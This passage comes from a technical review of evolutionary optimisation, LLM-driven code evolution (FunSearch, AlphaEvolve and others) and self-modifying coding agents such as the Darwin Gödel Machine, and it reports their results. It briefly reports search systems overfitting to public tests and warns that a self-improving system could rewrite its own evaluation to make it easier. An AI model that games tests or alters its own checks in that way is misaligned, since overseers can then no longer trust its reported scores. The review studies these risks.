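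Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, introduced EGGROLL to avoid this. It builds each noise matrix from two short lists of random numbers, $a$ and $b$, multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. The result is a *rank-one* matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, this takes 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. The noisy layer then computes

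$$(W+\sigma ab^{\top})x = Wx + \sigma a\,(b^{\top}x).$$

All copies use the same $W$, so the processor can compute $Wx$ for many of them together. The noise adds little computation, since $b^{\top}x$ is a single number that multiplies the list $a$. For models with a billion weights and large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES. Training reached up to 91% of the speed of running the model alone.

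Restricting the noise so severely might seem to make the estimate much worse. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated the effect for an $m \times n$ matrix on a landscape that slopes evenly. With $N$ independent noise matrices, each tried with both signs, the expected squared error is $\kappa/N$ times the squared length of the gradient, where

$$\kappa = mn+1+\frac{2(m+n+1)}{r}$$

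and $r$ is the number of rank-one pieces in each noise matrix. Ordinary noise has only the first two terms. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix these come to 1,000,001, and rank-one noise adds $2 \times 2{,}001 = 4{,}002$, an increase of 0.4%. At a width of 4,096, which is typical of a model with 8 billion weights, the increase is about 0.1%. The estimate was already so noisy that the shortcut hardly matters. The update is not restricted to rank one either, because it adds up many different noise matrices.

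Rank-one noise can also change the average direction of the update, however large the population. Kaya and Hashemi proved that the average update is exactly the gradient on a quadratic landscape, where the curvature is the same everywhere, but it need not be on other landscapes. They built an example with a 2 × 2 matrix in which rank-one noise moves the weights away from a peak they should settle on. The problem arises when the noise reaches parts of the landscape shaped differently from the area around the peak. Smaller noise or a higher rank reduces the problem.

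The size of the noise also matters for ordinary ES. A noise vector has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so if $\sigma$ stays fixed as networks grow, the copies move further from the original. Sarkar and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the average ES update approaches the ordinary gradient if $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$. A network with 100 times as many weights therefore needs noise less than a tenth as large. If $\sigma$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, some distortion can remain, and if it shrinks more slowly, the distortion can grow without limit on some smooth landscapes.

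Under the theorem's conditions, ES becomes gradient descent on average, but its sampling error still depends on the number of copies. In practice, the noise also cannot be arbitrarily small, because erratic jumps in the score can hide the signal, as Dailey and colleagues found.

Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO on Countdown, using the same hardware for the same amount of time. A model with 1.5 billion weights solved 35% of the problems after training with EGGROLL and 23% after training with GRPO. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 13% to 30% on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Both were RWKV models, an unusual design that leaves more memory free for noisy copies. On Qwen models, which use the standard Transformer design, EGGROLL and GRPO did about equally well.

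Kaya and Hashemi then made the method more efficient. EGGROLL tests each noise matrix with both a plus and a minus sign and compares the two scores. Their version tests each matrix once and compares its score with the average score of the other copies, so the same amount of computation tests twice as many directions. In 14 tuning experiments with equal training time, it did significantly better in 11 and significantly worse in none. On school mathematics problems, it improved a model with 8 billion weights by a further 14.1 percentage points.

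### A language model from random weights

Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to train a language model from scratch. All its weights were 8-bit integers. It had none of the smooth functions that networks normally apply between layers, and relied instead on results being cut off when they fell outside the 8-bit range. Such a network is awkward to train with backpropagation, but ES only requires running it.

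The model had six layers with a width of 256 and learned to predict text one character at a time. The researchers varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576. With the largest population, the model scored 3.40 bits per byte on unseen text (lower is better). A Transformer with the same number of layers and width, trained by gradient descent on equally large batches of data, scored 3.58. With a population of 2, the evolved model did much worse.

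This is an impressive demonstration, but both models are weak. Large language models typically need less than one bit per byte. The Transformer was also not a strong baseline, because it was trained with plain gradient descent instead of an optimizer such as AdamW. The largest ES run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Sarkar and colleagues see a possible use for ES where data is scarce and computation is plentiful, since a larger population extracted more from the same text.

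The most informative difference from tuning is the population size. A standard Transformer of these dimensions has about 5 million weights. If the evolved model is similar in size, its largest population had about one copy per five weights, while Qiu and colleagues used about one per 17 million weights even with their smallest model. At the higher ratio, a model with 7 billion weights would need around 1.5 billion copies per update. Nobody knows whether it would need that many, because a larger network may not have more directions that matter. But no one has used ES to train a competent language model from random weights.

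### What tuning leaves to gradient descent

Turing's remark about rewards and punishments helps explain why tuning is so much easier. In Dailey and colleagues' runs, ES received 30 scores at each of 500 updates, or 15,000 scores. Those scores determine the final model, given the starting weights and the random seeds. Even if each score carried 32 bits of information, they would total 60 kilobytes, about as much text as a long magazine article, which could hardly hold a model's knowledge of language, arithmetic and the world.

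ES must therefore have been adjusting abilities the model already had. The model had learned them through gradient descent on text, where every word provides a correct answer and backpropagation uses each error to correct every weight. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit when its only feedback is a reward for each answer, and companies also apply it to models that have already learned from text.

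ES can train networks from random weights when the task is simple enough. Zhang and colleagues did so with handwritten digits and eventually reached 99% accuracy by improving their method. Dailey and colleagues did the same kind of task using 16 copies of a network with 60,000 weights. In *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies*, Patankar and Gowda (2026) trained a small *spiking* network, whose units either fire or stay silent, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. EGGROLL reached 79.21% on a digit task, while gradient descent with an artificial, smoothed derivative reached 94.03%. Patankar and Gowda were limited to 100 ES updates, and they think this partly explains the gap.

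Deception remains a problem too. Such and colleagues tested ES on a version of Lehman and Stanley's maze in which the network received an image of the whole maze. ES never reached the exit. In eight of ten runs it did not get through a narrow corridor near the start, probably because most noisy copies crashed into the walls. ES follows the average score of its copies, so the few that got further could not outweigh the rest. A genetic algorithm that selected for novelty, with a population of 20,000, evolved a network with more than four million weights that found the exit.

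## Language models as the source of mutations

A small enough change to a network's weights has a small effect, so evolution strategies can follow a gradient toward better performance. Programs are harder to evolve because one wrong character can stop them from running, and an improvement may require changes in several places at once. Since 2022, researchers have tackled this problem by having a language model write the changes, a method called code evolution.

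### Why random edits rarely help

If a mutation can replace any character of a program with any of 100 symbols, a 1,000-character program has 99,000 neighbours one replacement away and almost five billion two replacements away. Hardly any of them are valid code. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) explains that genetic programming avoids this huge search space by building in human knowledge. It treats programs as trees or graphs and mutates them in larger pieces, such as a whole if-statement. More of the mutated programs run, but people have to choose the pieces, and the mutations are still made without regard to whether they will improve the program.

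Random edits to whole statements often leave a program working. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, randomly copied, deleted or swapped existing code in 22 programs, and on average 36.8% of the edits left the program passing all its tests. They also planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each that still passed the original tests. For eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to fix the bug. But an edit that leaves a program passing the same tests as before usually gives it no advantage in selection, as in Langdon's bloated programs. Most random edits therefore either do damage or make no visible difference.

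Random mutation does worst when several changes have to happen together, as in the gap problem. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) measured this with a short program that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. The researchers planted up to five bugs, misnaming the four variables one by one and then changing the divisor from two to three, and tested whether a single mutation could fix them all. The success rate of ordinary genetic-programming mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 tries fixed all five.

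A language model with 300 million weights could fix all five bugs in one edit. Its success rate fell noticeably only with the fifth bug, which was a different kind from the others. The model was a *diff model*, trained on changes that programmers had saved on the website GitHub. Each training example contained a file, a short message describing a change, and the change itself. To get a mutation, the researchers gave the model a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function".

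The model concentrates its guesses in a tiny part of the search space, which remains as large as before. There are about $10^{301}$ ways to write a line of 125 characters. Suppose a model needs half a bit per character, on average, to predict ordinary code. It then writes a particular ordinary line of that length about once in $2^{62.5}$, or $6.5 \times 10^{18}$, tries, and many other lines would do the same job. If the necessary line is less predictable and takes three bits per character, the odds fall to about one in $10^{113}$. The search would then have to approach it through intermediate programs that make the line more predictable.

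Summing four bits is a familiar task for a model trained on GitHub, so Lehman and colleagues also tested the model on a task absent from its training data. In Sodarace, a program describes a two-dimensional robot made of masses and springs, and a simulator measures how far the robot travels. Each run started from one mediocre hand-written program and used MAP-Elites, with 1,728 cells for different heights, widths and masses. After about a million edits per run, the runs from most starting programs had filled nearly all the cells. Further training on successful edits made the model a much better source of mutations.

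The model's edits were more useful after the researchers redesigned the robot-building commands to look like ordinary Python. They also trained a model on the evolved robots to invent a suitable one for each terrain, but it kept producing the same robot when they varied the height of a tunnel. They hoped eventually to achieve open-ended search, in which agents would keep adding inventions to their world, as doors made keys worth inventing and keys led to lock picks.

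### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to open problems in mathematics, using a Google DeepMind system called FunSearch. One of these was the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three on a line (lines wrap around, so 0 follows 2). In two dimensions, the points 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, and no larger one exists. In eight dimensions, there are 6,561 points to choose from and, by the researchers' estimate, around $3^{1600}$, or $10^{763}$, possibilities.

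FunSearch searched for a function that assigns priorities to points, rather than searching through those sets directly. People wrote a skeleton program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line. The language model wrote only the priority function. Any such function that runs produces a valid cap set, so nearly every working candidate gets a meaningful score.

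The first function gave every point the same priority. At each step, FunSearch showed the model two earlier functions, labelling the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, and asked it to write version 2. To preserve variety, it kept several separate populations, called *islands*. Every four hours, it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each emptied island with the best program from a surviving island.

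This produced a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. It took about a million samples from the model, and only 4 of 140 runs succeeded.

People also improved the search by reading its output. In a related problem, FunSearch raised the known lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the evolved program treated certain coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the search to symmetric solutions, a much smaller space, and the bound rose to 2.2202, a gain more than four times as large as the first.

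FunSearch also found practical rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. For 100,000 items, a standard rule used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the evolved rule used 0.03% more. Romera-Paredes and colleagues concluded that the method works best with a fast evaluator, a score that reflects partial improvement, and a skeleton with one part that can evolve. They considered theorem proving outside its scope because it was unclear how to score a partial proof.

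### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can change whole files. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, illustrate it with a program that trains an image classifier. The user marks the code that AlphaEvolve may change and supplies a function that scores the result. The system then repeats four steps:

1. **Build a prompt.** AlphaEvolve takes a program to improve from its archive, along with others for inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt. In the example, the current program classifies 86.2% of images correctly and an earlier one 79.6%.
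2. **Propose an edit.** The language model suggests doubling the number of blocks in the network from three to six and replacing the optimizer Adam with AdamW. It writes each change as a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
3. **Evaluate the result.** AlphaEvolve applies the edit, runs the new program and records its scores. It can begin with a quick test and run the expensive ones only if the program does well.
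4. **Update the archive.** Promising programs become available for later prompts. The archive combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, so it keeps some variety as well as the highest scores.

Most of the suggestions come from a fast model, with occasional ones from a slower and more capable model. Novikov and colleagues compare the system with its forerunner:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
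| Code that evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips in parallel |
| Benefit from larger models | None | Yes |

### Results in mathematics and at Google

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 scalar multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. The reduction compounds when a program divides a large matrix into blocks, and those blocks into smaller ones. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, the reduction relative to Strassen's method is $1-(48/49)^5$, or about 10%.

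According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found this method by evolving a program that uses gradient descent to search for multiplication methods. The improvements to that program took 15 mutations. Evolution changed the discrete choices in the code, and gradient descent adjusted the numbers.

The researchers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. One improvement concerned the *kissing number*, the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions.

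Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. A new scheduling rule recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another program made one of the main calculations in Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Because Gemini generates AlphaEvolve's mutations, AlphaEvolve helped to speed up the training of the model it runs on, but a single 1% gain is far too small to start runaway self-improvement.

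Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports much wider use a year later. Google now regularly uses the system to help design its AI chips. In two days it found better rules for managing a cache (a small store of frequently used data), a task that had taken people months. It reduced the extra writing done by Google's Spanner database by 20%. Outside computing, it improved a program that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, which cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. In mathematics, it helped solve problems posed by Paul Erdős and improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers and the travelling salesman problem. A July 2026 update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) says the system is now generally available to Google Cloud customers.

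These results are valuable, and blind mutation seems unlikely to have produced many of them. But Google DeepMind mostly compares them with earlier methods, which does not show how much the evolutionary search contributes. A language model that made many attempts without it might have found some of the same programs.

### A simple baseline at $20 a problem

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this possibility on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a publicly available system designed to use few samples. ShinkaEvolve chooses parents carefully, rejects programs too similar to earlier ones, and learns which of several language models to use.

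They compared it with two much simpler methods. In *repeated sampling*, the language model writes many programs independently and the experimenter keeps the best. In *sampling in rounds*, the model writes a batch of programs, then receives a random selection of those that ran and writes another batch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs as parents. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem.

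| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

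Across the nine problems, sampling in rounds beat ShinkaEvolve on four, tied on two and lost on three. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. Both of these simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization problems from programming contests, and sampling in rounds beat a specialized system on six of ten machine-learning competitions.

Selection adds little when the model already writes good programs fairly often, just as random search did well in architecture search because good candidates were common. On the kissing number problem, however, all three low-budget methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the gap does not show which of its advantages mattered.

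Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so small differences are unreliable. Their main finding, that a much simpler method is competitive, is better supported because it recurs across several kinds of task. They also cite a 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple pipeline rivalled AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

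The knowledge that people put into the setup made a large difference. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem states the best known result, suggests putting larger circles near the centre and names a suitable optimization library. The system reached its previously published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a minimal prompt.

Changing the search space mattered even more. For the uncertainty inequality, every method had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions and make it easier to optimize, and every method reached 0.3482, also for $20. This further improvement of 0.0039 was about twenty times what search had gained with the old formulation. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, had a similar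 experience when they applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. Gideoni and colleagues recount that a good formulation or a hint about a theorem could decide whether the system improved a bound or got stuck.

Evaluation can also mislead the search. Gideoni and colleagues examined systems that design *scaffolds*, programs that call a language model several times to answer a question. If 50 scaffolds are equally good, but random error in their test scores has a standard deviation of four percentage points, the one with the highest score will look about nine points better than it is. In their experiment, the selected scaffolds all lost more than ten points on a new (and probably harder) set of mathematics questions. They did worse on those questions than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

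### What the runs spend their effort on

Final scores do not show how a search reached them. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of full records from 121 runs. Each run lasted 100 steps, and together they used four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, and five language models on mathematical and programming tasks.

In a typical run, about 30% of added lines were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier. Restoring a line can be sensible after a bad change, but the share of restored lines kept rising in 118 of the 121 runs. Half of the best programs for mathematics were no more than six edits from the starting program, and the median for the programming contests was four. Most proposals failed, which is normal in evolution, but open-ended search would need to accumulate many more stepping stones than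 these short lineages contain.

The researchers then tested how much of the later progress was just parameter tuning. They took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs on mathematical problems and used Bayesian optimization to adjust only their numerical settings, with just 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, tuning matched or beat the full run's best score. On one geometry problem, evolution reached 0.521 in 100 steps, while tuning an earlier program from the same run gave 0.886.

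Evolution still had to find the structure that the optimizer tuned. Edits that added an outside software library, made the code more efficient or changed its overall design were the most likely to raise the score, but the systems more often adjusted numbers. It would make sense to have the language model propose designs and leave the tuning to methods that need less compute.

In the programming contests, the searches sometimes adapted too closely to the public tests. Two of the four systems did so on at least 30% of the problems that the researchers rescored with hidden tests. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests.

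The repetition may come partly from the language models themselves. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a model mutate a small program in chains of 300 steps, and they accepted every valid change. They did not score the programs, so selection could not narrow the search. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a structure that had already appeared. Such a chain visits about twenty structures in 300 steps. The edits mostly swapped details, such as left for right, within the same few templates.

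Random mutation did not show comparable repetition. The experiment used a very small language and its main model was cheap, but the repetition persisted across 50 prompts and several model families. A language model makes more sensible changes than random mutation, which explores widely but rarely improves anything. But the model tends to repeat its changes, so a long search needs some way to make it try others.

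### Evidence that the search design matters

*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) first prompts a language model for a series of solutions, each time with instructions to depart from the earlier ones. It stores them all, even those that score badly, in an archive based on MAP-Elites. A small model then makes about 90% of the edits. A larger model periodically receives good programs from distant parts of the archive and proposes one that takes a different approach from all of them.

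LEVI scored best on six of seven problems from computer-systems research. On most of the seven it spent $4.50, compared with $15 to $30 for published runs of other systems that used stronger models. Because the systems in such comparisons differ in many ways, Tanveer also ran four systems with the same small model and the same number of evaluations. On a problem about scheduling database transactions, LEVI averaged 67.6 over three runs, while OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, averaged 59.9.

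Removing the varied starting programs reduced LEVI's score from 68.3 to 62.8 on the same problem, and from 50.2 to 42.3 on another. This is good evidence that search design can matter a great deal, at least with a weaker model. But the controlled comparison did not include repeated sampling, and generating varied starting programs, LEVI's most useful component, is a kind of sampling. On the second problem, LEVI had nearly reached its best score after about 50 evaluations, so early variety seems to help more than many generations of mutation.

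Other evidence also favours careful design. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system that outperformed both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under matched conditions. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) examined what AlphaEvolve's method gains from putting scored programs into its prompts. Performance collapsed when the prompt contained randomly chosen earlier programs, even with their scores included. It fell far less when the prompt contained the best programs without their scores. The model was evidently learning more from good examples than from their scores.

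That result seems to conflict with the findings of Gideoni and colleagues, who also showed the model randomly chosen programs when sampling in rounds. The experiments used different language models and tasks, and sampling in rounds drew only on programs from the previous batch that had run successfully. A strong model may write enough good programs in each batch to learn from a random sample, whereas a weaker one may need selection to find them.

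### What people still supply

Users of these systems do much of the work before the search begins. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells them to provide working code and measures of how good the result is. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a human programmer similarly supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator for a cryptographic task. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users of AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that would guide it to valid solutions.

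Together, the user and the language model make a huge search space manageable. The user chooses a formulation in which good solutions are possible and partial success earns a higher score. The model mostly proposes changes like those a programmer would make. Neither kind of help is readily available for general AI. Nobody knows which skeleton to start from or how to score small steps towards general intelligence, and if the solution requires code unlike anything people have written, the model's bias towards familiar code could steer the search away from it.

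Newer models have already relaxed some of the earlier requirements for evolutionary search. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of samples where FunSearch had needed millions, and Novikov and colleagues found that it improved further with better models. Theorem proving, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues had excluded in 2023, became a successful application by 2026. A model that can write a whole correct proof depends less on scores for partial proofs. Better models can also propose larger changes. On a load-balancing problem, LEVI stayed at 57.2 with small models alone and reached 63.9 when a larger model proposed new designs.

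But these gains may leave less for evolution to do. The more likely a model is to write a good program directly, the closer repeated sampling comes to matching a complicated search. When Lehre gave Claude Fable 5.1 the exact definition of the seating problem, the model could reason its way to an efficient method instead of climbing a fitness landscape. Evolution would remain useful mainly on problems the model can't solve in a few attempts. None of the comparisons by Gideoni, Pelleriti or Tanveer used the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much search those models still need.

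A newer model could also propose the formulation and the evaluator. Gideoni and colleagues point out that today's systems usually leave those parts fixed, which limits how open-ended code evolution can be. Changing them is fairly safe in mathematics, because a new formulation of the uncertainty inequality is useful only if it yields a valid bound for the original problem, and people or a proof checker can verify that. But a system that rewrote its own test of general intelligence might make the test easier, and there is no comparable way to check that a higher score still meant greater intelligence.

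## AI agents that evolve their own code

AlphaEvolve rewrites programs that people want to improve, but its own code stays the same. If a system could also rewrite the code that does the rewriting, each improvement might help it find the next one. Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement*. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) traces the idea back several decades. In the 1980s, for example, the program EURISKO could generate, test and modify its own problem-solving rules, but it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove bad rules.

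### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a machine that would change itself only after proving that the change was useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine's software has two parts. One acts in the world, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts with axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, the costs of computing and whatever people know about the environment. The machine's goal is to maximize the total reward it can expect between now (time $t$) and the end of its life (time $T$):

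$$u=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives a higher $u$ than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new program, which can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The machine switches to a new program only if it can prove that switching now leads to a higher expected reward than keeping its current code and continuing to search, since the search might find an even better program. If switching now leads to an expected total reward of 110 and searching a little longer leads to 120, the machine cannot prove that it should switch now, so it waits. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine never gets stuck at a local optimum, although this guarantee depends on its axioms, its resources and its initial way of searching for proofs.

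The machine must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove useful with the time and memory it has, which rules out most of the changes an engineer would want to try. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI programmer. If the tool's designer tuned it for one setup, it may cause confusion in another. Whether it helps depends on how the underlying language model was trained and which tasks come up. Nobody has axioms from which to prove this either way, so a faster theorem prover would not solve the problem.

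### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system evolves *coding agents*, programs that repeatedly call a language model and let it run commands and edit files until it has finished a programming task. Changing a coding agent is a programming task, so the researchers reasoned that an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at changing itself.

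The search begins with one simple agent. It uses the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running commands and one that can only view or overwrite whole files. The system then produces 80 new agents by repeating these steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few working children.
2. **Diagnose a weakness.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, then describes one general improvement.
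3. **Edit the code.** The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. **Test the child.** The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on the harder benchmark the best agents go on to another 140.
5. **Keep the result.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

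The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks the agent solves and $n$ is its number of working children. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be chosen.

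Zhang and colleagues ran the system on the benchmarks SWE-bench, where agents must fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot, which has smaller tasks in several programming languages. They also tried versions with one part of the method removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
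| No archive, so each change builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Each change builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The Polyglot scores in the table come from a sample of tasks. On the whole benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad change held back everything that followed. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, so a search that always built on the best agent would have abandoned that line. Self-modification helped too. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent wrote every change.

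A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Removing either the archive or self-modification cut the cost to about $10,000. All versions produced the same number of agents, so the comparison does not show what the cheaper versions could have done with the same money.

Most of the changes were sensible engineering. The best SWE-bench agent could view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. It also tried again if it had changed only the test files, and it used a model to choose among several attempts. The best human-designed open-source agent scored 51.0% on the same tasks.

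### What evolves and what stays fixed

Evolution changes only the program around the language model, including the agent's instructions, its tools and the order of its steps. The model's weights stay fixed, as do the benchmark, the diagnosis step, and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. The language model supplies the programming knowledge behind every edit, which is why 80 candidates can be enough in a space as large as all Python programs.

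The choice of model can matter more than the evolution. In the Polyglot run, the agents took the tests with a small model, o3-mini. When Zhang and colleagues gave the unmodified starting agent Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, it scored 32.0% on the whole benchmark, slightly more than the evolved agent had scored with o3-mini. The evolved agent scored 33.3% with the same model as the starting agent, so most of the benefit of evolution had disappeared.

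The SWE-bench improvements transferred much better. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the evolved agent 59.5%. A good program can therefore bring out a lot of ability that a model already has, but the gain varies widely between models and tasks.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses scores to choose agents, on the assumption that high-scoring agents will have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found only weak support for this assumption. The correlation between the score used to choose an agent and the best result among its descendants was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

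Their system instead judges an agent by its *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants. It adds up the tests that the whole clade has passed and divides by the number it has attempted. Suppose two agents have these records:

| | Agent's own tests | Descendants' tests | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 of 10 | 6 of 20 | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Agent B | 4 of 10 | 13 of 20 | 17 of 30 (57%) |

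Agent A has the better score, but the new system would usually choose B as the next parent. The choice is partly random, so agents that have had few tests still get a chance. The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop spending money on an agent that keeps failing. The estimate it uses to choose parents had a correlation of 0.78 with the descendants' best results on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after Wang and colleagues excluded the tests that would have made the comparison circular.

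Better predictions brought only a small gain in the final scores. Both systems started at 40% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. The new system reached 56.7% (34 tasks) and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% (32 tasks), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new system used less than half as many processor-hours as the other, partly because it starts new work as soon as a processor becomes free.

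In a larger run with 8,000 tests, the score on all 500 tasks rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The improvement carried over to 207 tasks that Wang and colleagues had not used in the search. The best agent solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. A leading human-designed agent using the same model did about as well, solving 39.6%.

Wang and colleagues also proved that, in this setting, a system with access to the true long-term value of each clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that searching for proofs uses no resources, which removes the main practical difficulty. The actual system must also estimate each clade's future from its past, so the Gödel machine's guarantee does not apply to it.

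### Sharing discoveries between branches

In both systems, a useful tool invented in one branch of the family tree cannot easily reach another. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) therefore choose two parents at a time and show each the other's code changes, failed attempts and test results. Each parent then produces a child that can borrow from both. This is similar to crossover, except that a language model can adapt a borrowed piece to the code around it.

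The method scored 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for the researchers' version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both methods produced the same number of agents, and a SWE-bench run cost about $13,000 with either. The new method's best agent included eight of nine important tools that appeared during the search, while the older method's best agent had five.

These scores overstate what evolution achieved. Two thirds of the way through each SWE-bench run, Weng and colleagues replaced the model Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The upgrade probably accounts for some of the rise from the starting score of 20.0%, though not for the difference between the two methods, since both received it. The two SWE-bench results also seem to come from test sets of different sizes, because 71.0% is not a possible score on 60 tasks and 56.7% is not possible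 on 500. The Polyglot comparison has fewer of these problems.

In another test, the researchers planted bugs in agents' code. Agents evolving in a group fixed the bugs in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with five for agents evolving alone. However, each faulty agent in a group could learn from a partner that didn't have the bug.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on diagnosis instructions that people wrote specifically for coding agents. These instructions are of little use for other tasks, and the system cannot change them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A *hyperagent* is a single program that contains a *task agent*, which does the work, and a *meta agent*, which can edit the whole program, including its own code. At first, the meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code.

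The researchers tested this on two tasks besides coding. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write the reward for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised by making the robot walk forward, and the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible. These are median scores from five runs:

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward |
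|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent cannot change | 0 | 0.213 |
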